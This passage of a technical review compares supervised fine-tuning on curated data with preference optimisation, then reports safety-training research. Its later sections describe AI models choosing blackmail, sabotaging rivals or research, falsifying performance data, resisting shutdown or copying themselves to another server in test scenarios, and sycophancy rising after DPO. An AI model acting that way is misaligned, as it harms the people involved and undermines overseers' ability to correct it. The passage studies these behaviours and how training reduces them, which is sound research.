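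One of these programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3's score on GSM8K to 72.2%, though none of the base models scored above 29.6% unaided. A program of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After ordinary post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made hardly any difference, although the post-training data had included the benchmark's training problems, which may partly explain this. So LIMA's supporters and critics can both be right, since a little information produces most of a base model's improvement but the last few points require far more.

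A model can represent the right answer and still answer wrongly, so it also matters how post-training changes its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could identify whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the models' internal states, but the models answered poorly, and post-training made their answers worse on average. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training fixed the answers of several models that had failed. Both results fit the idea that post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it already represents.

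Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but it began to rank chat messages the wrong way round. Accurate examples can therefore change a model's answers, as the argument requires, but make them worse on a different kind of text.

### From filtering to reinforcement learning

It isn't obvious that imitating the answers a good filter accepts improves a model the way reinforcement learning does. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue that it does, using a proof that builds on older work in robot control.

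Take one prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the candidate answers. The reward $R(x,y)$ is 1 if the filter accepts answer $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which here is the share of the model's answers that the filter would accept:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right]$$

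The second form averages over the answers in the original data, but weights each one by how much more often the trained model would write it. It is valid as long as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ could have written anything that the trained model might write. For every positive number $u$, $u\ge 1+\log u$, and the two sides are equal only at $u=1$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[R(x,y)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\right]=a\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+c$$

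Here $a$ is the share of the original answers that the filter accepts, $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the set of accepted answers, and $c$ does not depend on $\theta$. The SFT loss on accepted answers is the negative of the average of $\log\pi_\theta$ over $\mathcal{D}^+$, so reducing it raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, reach a similar bound through Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. With rewards of 0 or 1, their version becomes

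$$\log J(\theta)\;\ge\;-\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p^+(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

where $p^+$ is the distribution of accepted answers. If SFT copies that distribution perfectly, the divergence is zero and $J$ has to be 1, so every answer the model gives will pass the filter. Eysenbach and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a loop in which a developer finds good data, imitates it, and then uses the better model to find better data. SFT on a fixed dataset is one turn of that loop.

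The proof covers only the qualities that the filter measures. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues could rely on votes to find good answers on Stack Exchange, but they had to choose Reddit answers by hand because the most upvoted ones were often jokes. LIMA had no preference-trained component, but its data still depended on human preferences, since votes show which answers people liked.

### Tightening the bound

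The lower bound equals the true objective $J$ only while the trained model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give the accepted answers the same probabilities. If the filter accepts 40% of the original answers, $J$ and the bound are both 0.4 before training. Once the model has copied the accepted answers perfectly, each one is $1/0.4=2.5$ times as likely as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $J$ is then 1, but the bound is $0.4\times(1+\log 2.5)$, or about 0.77. As the gap widens, the update that most improves the bound may no longer be the one that most improves the reward.

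Discarding failures matters when acceptance is partly luck. Qin and Springenberg imagine two levers, a left one that succeeds half the time and a right one that always succeeds. Somebody pulls them at random, and a developer keeps only the successful pulls. Two-thirds of these are of the right lever, so a model trained on them pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and succeeds 5/6 of the time. It should always pull the right lever, but the filter has removed the evidence that every failure came from the left one.

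Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT, adds a distribution $q$ that the developer can choose:

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;a\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^+}\!\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+c'$$

The constant $c'$ again does not depend on $\theta$. Setting $q=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives ordinary SFT, and the closer $q$ is to the trained model, the tighter the bound. In practice, $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training, so an example's weight grows as the model assigns it more probability. If the lever-puller trains to completion before each update of $q$, its share of left pulls falls from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/9, and its average reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 to 0.94. Dividing by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ recovers some of the information the filter discarded, because it accounts for how often each lever was tried.

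The weights can easily become very large. An answer's weight is a product over its tokens, so if $q$ makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does, the answer gets a weight of about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and smooth the weights, which limits how far they can tighten the bound.

The method was tested by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 1,000 curated solutions to hard problems. The resulting model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so that is 20 correct answers against 17. The gain was 3.5 points on a science test and 0.4 points on another maths test. Probabilities under the model that wrote the solutions could not be computed, so the starting model was used as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead. The result is encouraging,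 but it is a loose test of the theory and gives little evidence about chat or safety.

In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) analysed a different scheme, which weights tokens by the model's own probabilities. The scheme also tightens the bound, but training with it is unstable on some tasks.

### Best-of-n selection

A pass/fail filter ignores differences among the answers it accepts. Best-of-n selection keeps some of that information, since it takes the highest-scoring of $n$ samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability that a particular answer wins, assuming no two answers have the same reward:

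$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y\mid x)^n-F^-(y\mid x)^n$$

$F$ is the probability that a single sample from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $n$ samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $F^n$. Subtracting $(F^-)^n$, the probability that they all score strictly lower, gives the probability that $y$ is selected.

Beirami and colleagues also show how far this can move the model:

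$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The limit is 0.64 for $n=4$ and 1.84 for $n=16$. Earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence. It is nearly exact when each possible answer is very unlikely, which is usually true of long answers, but it can be far too high. For a model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large $n$ is.

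Best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely, because an answer must be among the $n$ samples to be selected. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this cap to limit the damage from an inaccurate reward model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to the solution of the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF.

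### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives A with probability 0.1, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.6, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The table compares what different methods would produce if training worked perfectly.

| Method | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
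| SFT on A and B, which the filter accepts | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| SFT on best-of-4 winners | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| KL-regularised optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

The filter removes C and divides the other two probabilities by their total, 0.4. Best-of-4 returns C only if all four samples are C, which has probability $0.6^4$, or 0.13. It returns A whenever A appears, which has probability $1-0.9^4$, or 0.34, and it returns B otherwise. The optimum multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/0.5}$, giving 5.46 for A, 2.22 for B and 0.60 for C, and divides these values by their total.

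The filter doesn't distinguish between A and B, so B is still three times as common as A because the original model produced it more often. Importance weighting wouldn't help, because the filter always accepts both answers and their weights stay equal. Another variant from Qin and Springenberg would help, because it counts an answer once for every quality threshold the answer passes. If A passes two thresholds and B passes one, A's share rises to 0.4 and the average reward rises to 1.4, still without a preference loss.

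Best-of-4 uses only the order of the rewards, not their size, so the result would be the same if A were worth 20. It also leaves C at 13%, because sometimes all four samples are C. A developer can fix this by dropping any prompt whose best sample scores too low, or by drawing more samples. With $n=16$, A rises to 81% and C falls to almost zero.

The KL-regularised optimum uses the full rewards, but it protects less against mistakes in them. It makes A more than six times as likely as before, whereas best-of-4 can make it at most four times as likely. If the reward model is wrong about A, the optimum therefore amplifies the error more. It also leaves C with some probability, because removing C entirely would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward.

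The optimum scores higher partly because it moves further from the original model. If $\beta$ is set so that it moves only as far as the filter does, its average reward is 1.51, still well above the filter's 1.25. At the same distance as best-of-4, its average reward is 1.26, compared with 1.21 for best-of-4. In this example, best-of-n selection earns nearly as much reward as optimisation at the same distance, and a pass/fail filter earns noticeably less.

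### What selection leaves out

These figures are for a model that reproduces its SFT target distribution exactly. A real model has to generalise from a limited number of examples, and SFT has no equivalent of DPO's rejected answers to show it what to avoid. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, points out that training without negative examples keeps the model close to the distribution that produced the data. This limits how much the model can improve before the developer has to sample new answers from it.

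Selection also can't help if the model produces no good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a base model gives to high-quality answers, and argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for post-training and best-of-n to succeed. If one answer in a hundred is good, 16 samples will include a good one about 15% of the time, and 100 samples about 63%. If one in a million is good, even 1,000 samples will almost always include none. RLHF has the same problem because it also learns from answers the model samples. In the three-answer example, a fourth answer with probability zero would stay at zero under every method in the table, however good it was.

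When a model can't produce good answers itself, developers usually take them from a stronger teacher model. The teacher must then be able to produce good answers, and the student may learn to write things it would never have written before, which goes beyond choosing among its own answers. The lower bound is also loose from the start, because the student and teacher assign different probabilities to answers before training begins. This reliance on the teacher may be why, in the PiKa experiments, switching to a weaker teacher did far more harm than switching to a different reward model.

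## Can curated data alone match preference-trained chat models?

Curated data alone can match some preference-trained chat models, if "alone" means only that the model being trained gets no preference training. On chat benchmarks, Llama-3-8B, a small base model from Meta, scored higher after training on only PiKa's 30,000 examples than the chat model Meta had made from it with SFT and preference optimisation. That lead didn't extend to maths, and adding a preference loss raised the PiKa model's score much further.

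### SFT against Meta's chat model

Yin and colleagues used only SFT to fine-tune Llama-3-8B on PiKa and on other open datasets, and compared the resulting models with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled win rates.

| Training data for Llama-3-8B | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
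| Meta's own, with preference training | Over 10 million | 28.4 | 24.5 | 71.7 |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 50.6 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.4 | 7.7 | 67.0 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.8 | 11.7 | 48.8 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 24.1 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| PiKa | 30,000 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 52.8 |

A preference-trained teacher doesn't guarantee good data. Models trained on UltraChat and WildChat did badly on chat, even though OpenAI's chat models generated the answers in both datasets. A model trained on Magpie-Pro, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated, almost equalled Meta's model on Arena-Hard. A model trained on PiKa beat both by at least nine points.

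The lead shrinks to nearly a tie when the two models' answers to everyday requests are compared directly. With Meta's model as the baseline on AlpacaEval 2, PiKa's length-controlled win rate was 52.4% and its plain win rate was 50.3%, each with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

PiKa also worked on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. Alibaba's chat versions had been through both SFT and preference optimisation. In direct comparisons with these, the PiKa versions had length-controlled win rates of 55% at 0.5 billion parameters, 71% at 1.5 billion, 63% at 3 billion and 59% at 7 billion. Against GPT-4 Turbo, PiKa raised the 3-billion model's win rate from 6.8% to 14.8% and the 7-billion model's from 29.0% to 32.6%. The smallest model stayed below 2%, so its win over Alibaba's version means little in practice.

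One Magpie experiment tests more directly whether SFT can reproduce the effect of preference training, because the teacher was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues trained the matching base model on 300,000 of the teacher's filtered answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the student about matched its teacher, winning 49.3% of direct comparisons after the length correction. On Arena-Hard, it scored 14.9 against the teacher's 20.6. Using 3 million unfiltered examples instead of 300,000 raised the Arena-Hard score only from 15.8 to 16.1. Copying a preference-trained model's answers was enough to match it on ordinary requests, but left a gap on hard ones that more of the same data didn't close.

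PiKa outperformed the same model with the help of a much stronger teacher, GPT-4o. When Yin and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct instead to answer 10,000 PiKa questions, the model trained on those answers scored 14.6 on AlpacaEval 2, far below the 28.4 of Meta's model.

### Do harder questions make better data?

Yin and colleagues attribute much of PiKa's success to the difficulty of its questions. To test this, they had GPT-4o write easier versions of PiKa questions on the same topics and answer them, then repeated the process to get even easier questions. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples at each difficulty level.

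| 10,000 examples from | Rated difficulty | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa | 7.39 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| PiKa, rewritten once | 3.64 | 24.4 | 17.8 |
| PiKa, rewritten twice | 2.91 | 21.9 | 15.0 |
| PiKa's method without personas | 3.11 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Magpie-Pro | 2.65 | 15.4 | 16.9 |

Harder questions clearly went with better scores. Three random samples of 10,000 PiKa examples scored between 30.1 and 31.0, so sampling luck can't explain the differences. But GPT-4o's answers changed along with the questions, and part of the benefit probably came from them. Harder questions usually need longer, more detailed answers, and PiKa's plain win rate was twice that of the easiest version, while its length-controlled win rate was only about 40% higher.

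Variety also matters. The questions written without personas repeated one another almost exactly, and they scored eight points lower than the twice-rewritten ones despite being about as hard. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they compared two sets of 100,000 examples, both generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Self-Instruct set, whose requests stayed close to the seed tasks, scored 7.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while the Magpie set scored 20.2.

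Choosing good answers to easy questions was much less effective. Yin and colleagues trained a model on the 30,000 Magpie-Pro examples that PiKa's reward model scored highest. It got 20.9, compared with 32.8 for PiKa and 24.1 for the usual 300,000 filtered examples. Xu and colleagues tried six filters on Magpie-Pro, and the resulting models all scored between 23.2 and 25.2. For these datasets, the questions and the teacher made far more difference than the filter.

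### Data or algorithm?

Yin and colleagues also compared three families of data with and without DPO. All the models started from Llama-3-8B, and the scores are from Arena-Hard.

| Data | SFT only | SFT, then DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat for SFT, UltraFeedback for DPO | 3.6 | 25.3 | 21.7 |
| Magpie-Pro for both | 23.9 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| PiKa for both | 33.5 | 43.7 | 10.2 |

PiKa with SFT alone beat the UltraFeedback model by eight points and matched the DPO-trained Magpie-Pro model. A developer with poor data could therefore gain more from replacing it than from adding a preference loss. But DPO improved every model, including the one with the best data.

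Preference optimisation added ten points even though PiKa's SFT data already contained only the highest-scoring answer to each question. This is a problem for the argument that selecting data has the same effect as preference optimisation. If imitating the best answers were enough, training the model to distinguish them from worse ones should have added little.

The experiment holds the base model and the benchmark constant, but each row changes the questions, the teacher, the number of examples and the selection method at once. Nobody combined PiKa's SFT data with UltraFeedback's pairs, which would help separate the effects of the two stages. DPO also gave each model a second round of training, and no model was given more SFT instead for comparison. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have produced PiKa's ten-point gain, since going from 10,000 to 30,000 SFT examples raised its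 AlpacaEval 2 score by less than two points.

The size of the gain also varies between experiments. In Xu and colleagues' runs, DPO raised the Arena-Hard score of the filtered Magpie-Pro model from 18.9 to 35.7, a bigger gain than Yin and colleagues found. DPO with UltraFeedback raised another model's score only from 3.6 to 14.8. The two groups used different numbers of Magpie pairs and probably different judges, so their results both show that DPO helps but don't establish by how much.

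### Where the curated models fall short

Maths is the clearest weakness. PiKa's model solved 52.8% of GSM8K's problems, while Meta's solved 71.7%. The gap seems to come mostly from PiKa's data, which doesn't yet include maths or code reasoning examples. OpenHermes 2.5 reached 67.0% with SFT alone, and when Xu and colleagues added 150,000 maths, code and reasoning examples to Magpie-Pro, its score rose from 47.9% to 63.1%. However, OpenHermes 2.5 did badly on Arena-Hard, so doing well at maths with SFT doesn't guarantee doing well at chat.

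The judges are another reason for caution, because GPT-4o both wrote PiKa's answers and judged the models trained on them. PiKa's length-controlled lead over Meta's model was 4.5 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 3.6 with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.3 with GPT-5. OpenAI made all three judges, and no people judged the responses.

Length doesn't explain the lead on AlpacaEval 2, where PiKa's model wrote slightly shorter answers than Meta's and much shorter ones than Magpie-Pro's. A preference for style is harder to rule out on Arena-Hard, because those scores aren't corrected for length or formatting. PiKa's training answers are full of headings and bulleted lists, which a judge may favour regardless of content.

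The filtered Magpie-Pro model was slightly less safe than Meta's model when Xu and colleagues tested it on TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. It refused 80% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), while Meta's model refused 93%. It also refused 80% of direct requests for misuse, compared with 85% for Meta's model. But it did better on several privacy tests.

All these models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct dates from 2024. Beating it shows that a good SFT dataset can replace the preference training behind one fairly modest chat model. PiKa does not show whether SFT could replace the far more extensive optimisation behind a leading laboratory's 2026 model.

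### Does imitation copy ability or only style?

A win rate can rise without the model becoming more capable, and in 2023 this was the main objection to training on a chatbot's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 90,000 public ChatGPT conversations and answers and fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on them. Crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

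On exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, however, the imitation models did no better than the base models and sometimes did worse, even with more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT and an imitation model each explain how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly right and the imitation model's is completely wrong. A crowdworker without the relevant knowledge could easily miss this difference in accuracy.

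Imitating one narrow ability worked much better. Training LLaMA on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote to resemble those in one of the tests brought its accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's. Using a larger base model helped far more than collecting more conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broadly matching ChatGPT would take either a much better base model or an enormous and varied set of examples.

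PiKa partly fits this account. Its model had the best chat scores of those Yin and colleagues trained with SFT on open data, but the lowest score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference was small (62.9% against 64% to 66% for the others), but it is the opposite of what we would expect if better chat meant more knowledge.

Later distillation work met the conditions Gudibande and colleagues had set out. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from Ai2, an American research institute that publishes its data and training methods. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, Ai2 built an SFT dataset of about 2.3 million examples. Two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers. For coding problems and requests with precise constraints, Ai2 checked many of the answers with programs and kept those that passed.

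After SFT alone, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 94.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.6% on AIME 2025, a much harder competition. These scores can't be due to style, because a program marks the final answers. It probably helped that the training examples show the working as well as the result, that there are far more of them than in 2023, and that the base model had already seen a lot of maths.

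The student still learns mainly what the examples cover. OpenThinker3-7B, whose developers used only SFT on reasoning data, scored 94.5% on MATH, about the same as Ai2's model. But it scored only 51.7% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and 31.6% on Ai2's safety tests. Ai2's SFT model, which was also trained on chat, instruction-following and safety examples, scored 77.9% on IFEval and 65.8% on the safety tests. Gudibande and colleagues were right about the imitation data of 2023, but their results don't show that SFT can only teach style.

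### Starting without any preference-trained helper

None of the successes so far supports the strong sense of "alone", because the models they relied on (GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct and the models that generated Ai2's reasoning data) had themselves been trained beyond SFT. The three pipelines from 2022 and 2023 that avoid such models performed well against the models of their time. One of them, principle-driven self-alignment, even beat an RLHF-trained model on some benchmarks, but a comparable result against a modern chat model is hard to find.

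Another option is to keep the optimisation but remove the preference judgements. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) proposes this for human data, because RLHF needs people to supply both demonstrations and rankings. Learning the reward from demonstrations would make the rankings unnecessary. This would meet the strong sense only if people, or models without preference training, wrote the demonstrations.

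Ai2's RL-Zero experiments are the closest modern test of the strong sense. They apply reinforcement learning to the Olmo 3 base model with no SFT or DPO first. For maths, the model attempts 13,300 problems, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training reinforces the successful attempts. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no teacher, reward model or judge.

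The base model's AIME scores rose sharply within a few hundred steps, then more slowly. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose. According to *Olmo 3*, the 7-billion-parameter model came close to an earlier result for a 32-billion-parameter model trained for about ten times as many steps.

So a base model can learn to reason much better without a preference-trained helper during post-training. But this gain came from optimisation rather than curated data, on tasks where a program could check the answer. For the general chat version, Ai2 had to use another chat model as the judge. Even the maths version doesn't fully meet the strong sense, because a preference-trained model, OLMo 2 Instruct, wrote some of the text used to train the base model to handle long documents.

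### What each stage adds

If SFT on good data were enough, the later stages of a modern recipe would add little. Ai2's models are useful for checking this because Ai2 publishes scores after each stage. In 2024, it released Tülu 3, a recipe that begins with SFT on selected prompts and answers, continues with DPO on on-policy and off-policy pairs, and ends with RLVR. Olmo 3 keeps that order but adds a model judge for chat during reinforcement learning.

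The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models, with scores averaged over three runs. Instruct answers directly, and Think reasons first.

| Test | Instruct: SFT | + DPO | + RL | Think: SFT | + DPO | + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
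| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

DPO nearly doubled the Instruct model's chat score. Longer answers are probably not the main reason, because AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length and Ai2 limited the length difference between the two answers in each chat pair to 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning helped most with following precise instructions, which a program can check, and it also improved the Instruct model's maths and programming. No stage after SFT made much difference to knowledge, and the later stages did little for the Instruct model's safety score, which was already high.

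For maths, the type of SFT data mattered more than any later training stage. The Think model scored 57.6 on AIME 2025 after SFT alone, while the Instruct model scored 32.5 after all three stages, although the Think model also writes much more before answering.

Optimising for one skill can also undo gains in another. At 32 billion parameters, DPO raised the Think model's chat score from 69.1 to 78.6. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 74.2, and a longer run returned it to 69.1, its level after SFT. Over that longer run, the score for following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

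These figures measure what each stage adds to the earlier ones, so they don't show whether a stage could be left out. Ai2 tested that separately on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, averaging scores from ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, programming and instruction-following. SFT alone scored 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7, SFT with reinforcement learning 71.9, and all three stages 74.1. The differences are modest and come from single runs, but each kind of optimisation raised the score, and using both raised it most.

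Ai2 also ran the comparison missing for PiKa, with more SFT as the second round of training. It started from an SFT model with an average score of 70.3 and used pairs of answers. Qwen3-32B, a strong reasoning model, wrote the better answer in each pair, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote the worse one. Further SFT on the better answers lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ai2's explanation is that the better answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from, so copying them no longer helped, but the contrast with the worse answers was still useful.

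This is stronger evidence for using a preference loss than PiKa's ten-point gain, because the same good answers improved the model when used in DPO but made it worse when used in SFT. It doesn't show that the loss needs human preferences or a reward model, because Ai2 assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

The gains from DPO came with an increase in sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning.

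In the 2026 recipes that merge many specialist models into one, each specialist goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter on AI research. That outline omits DPO but still uses reinforcement learning to optimise each specialist after SFT.

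## Can curated data make a model behave well in situations it was not trained on?

Chat benchmarks mostly contain the kinds of request that training examples cover. Safety is harder, because a developer can't write an example for every situation where a model could do harm. The model has to generalise from its examples to situations that look quite different.

Preference optimisation doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations either. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, had been trained with RLHF, yet they sometimes chose blackmail in the agentic misalignment test. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this left a gap in the training, and that in unfamiliar scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs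 turn against people. They found some support for this in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, where Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI was given any name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had improved the Claude character more than the underlying model.

### Right actions without good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, after a prompted judge had removed any in which the model chose the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour across the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

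Selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think this model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an agent should behave. So a selector trained on preferences isn't automatically better than a prompted one. If its training comparisons came mostly from chats, its scores for agent transcripts are probably unreliable.

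Changing how the answers were written helped. The researchers sampled new answers under a hidden instruction, as Sun and colleagues had done. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and avoid deception. It also told the model to argue openly against rules that seemed unjust but leave the decision to people. Training on these answers cut misbehaviour to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

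Both sets of answers refuse to misbehave, but their reasoning differs. In one example without the hidden instruction, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats learns that a rival system may replace it. It spends most of its answer on the rival's faults, then says briefly that it won't sabotage the rival. In an example with the instruction, an AI that could falsify performance data explains why that would be wrong. It also objects that the comparison is unfair and plans to say so through proper channels. A filter that checks only the action accepts both answers, so it can't select for the better reasoning.

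### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset was much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. The model declines to pick a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests immediate action only for measures that are easy to reverse.

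Kutasov and colleagues describe six steps for making this data:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that separate prompts can cover.
2. Have Claude invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's request.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite the request, for example to cut background that a real user would leave out.
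5. Sample an answer under a hidden instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to follow it as closely as possible.

The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour after fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on each dataset.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
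| Test-like scenarios, filtered by a judge | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, best hidden instruction | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19% |

The advice data matched the largest test-like dataset with about 1/28 as many tokens. Nearly all of its benefit depended on the final rewrite (step 6). Without that rewrite, the answers still came from a model with a hidden instruction, but training on them was barely better than no extra training.

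Claude Sonnet 4, the model being trained, also wrote this data, because it behaved better on these requests than the more capable Claude Opus 4. It could recognise a better answer when given the relevant principle and time to revise, although it didn't reliably act on that principle as an agent. But Claude Sonnet 4 had already had preference training, so the experiment shows how much a small curated dataset can add after RLHF, and doesn't meet even the weak sense of "alone".

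### Why a good score can be weak evidence

Suppose one model learns not to use an employee's affair as leverage, and another learns to accept a legitimate decision to shut it down. Both will score perfectly on a test where the model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing the employee, but only the second is likely to behave well when it could copy itself to another server instead. A developer who has trained on thousands of similar scenarios can't tell from the score which lesson a model has learned, and so can no longer use the test to detect a model that would resist shutdown in other ways.

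Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Among the experimental models, the one trained on difficult advice scored best overall on a broad automated audit, ahead of models trained on up to 85 million tokens of test-like data.

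The advice data wasn't entirely independent of the test. Its format was very different, but its subject was fairly close. To produce it, the researchers started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for the model's own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles. The audit result is better evidence of generalisation because the audit covers many other kinds of misbehaviour.

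### Training on documents

If a model misbehaves partly because of the stories in its pretraining data, another remedy is to train it on different stories. Synthetic document training applies the ordinary next-token loss to machine-written articles, blog posts and fiction, rather than to chats between a user and an assistant. The developer normally trains a base model on these documents, then fine-tunes it on chats so that it can hold a conversation.

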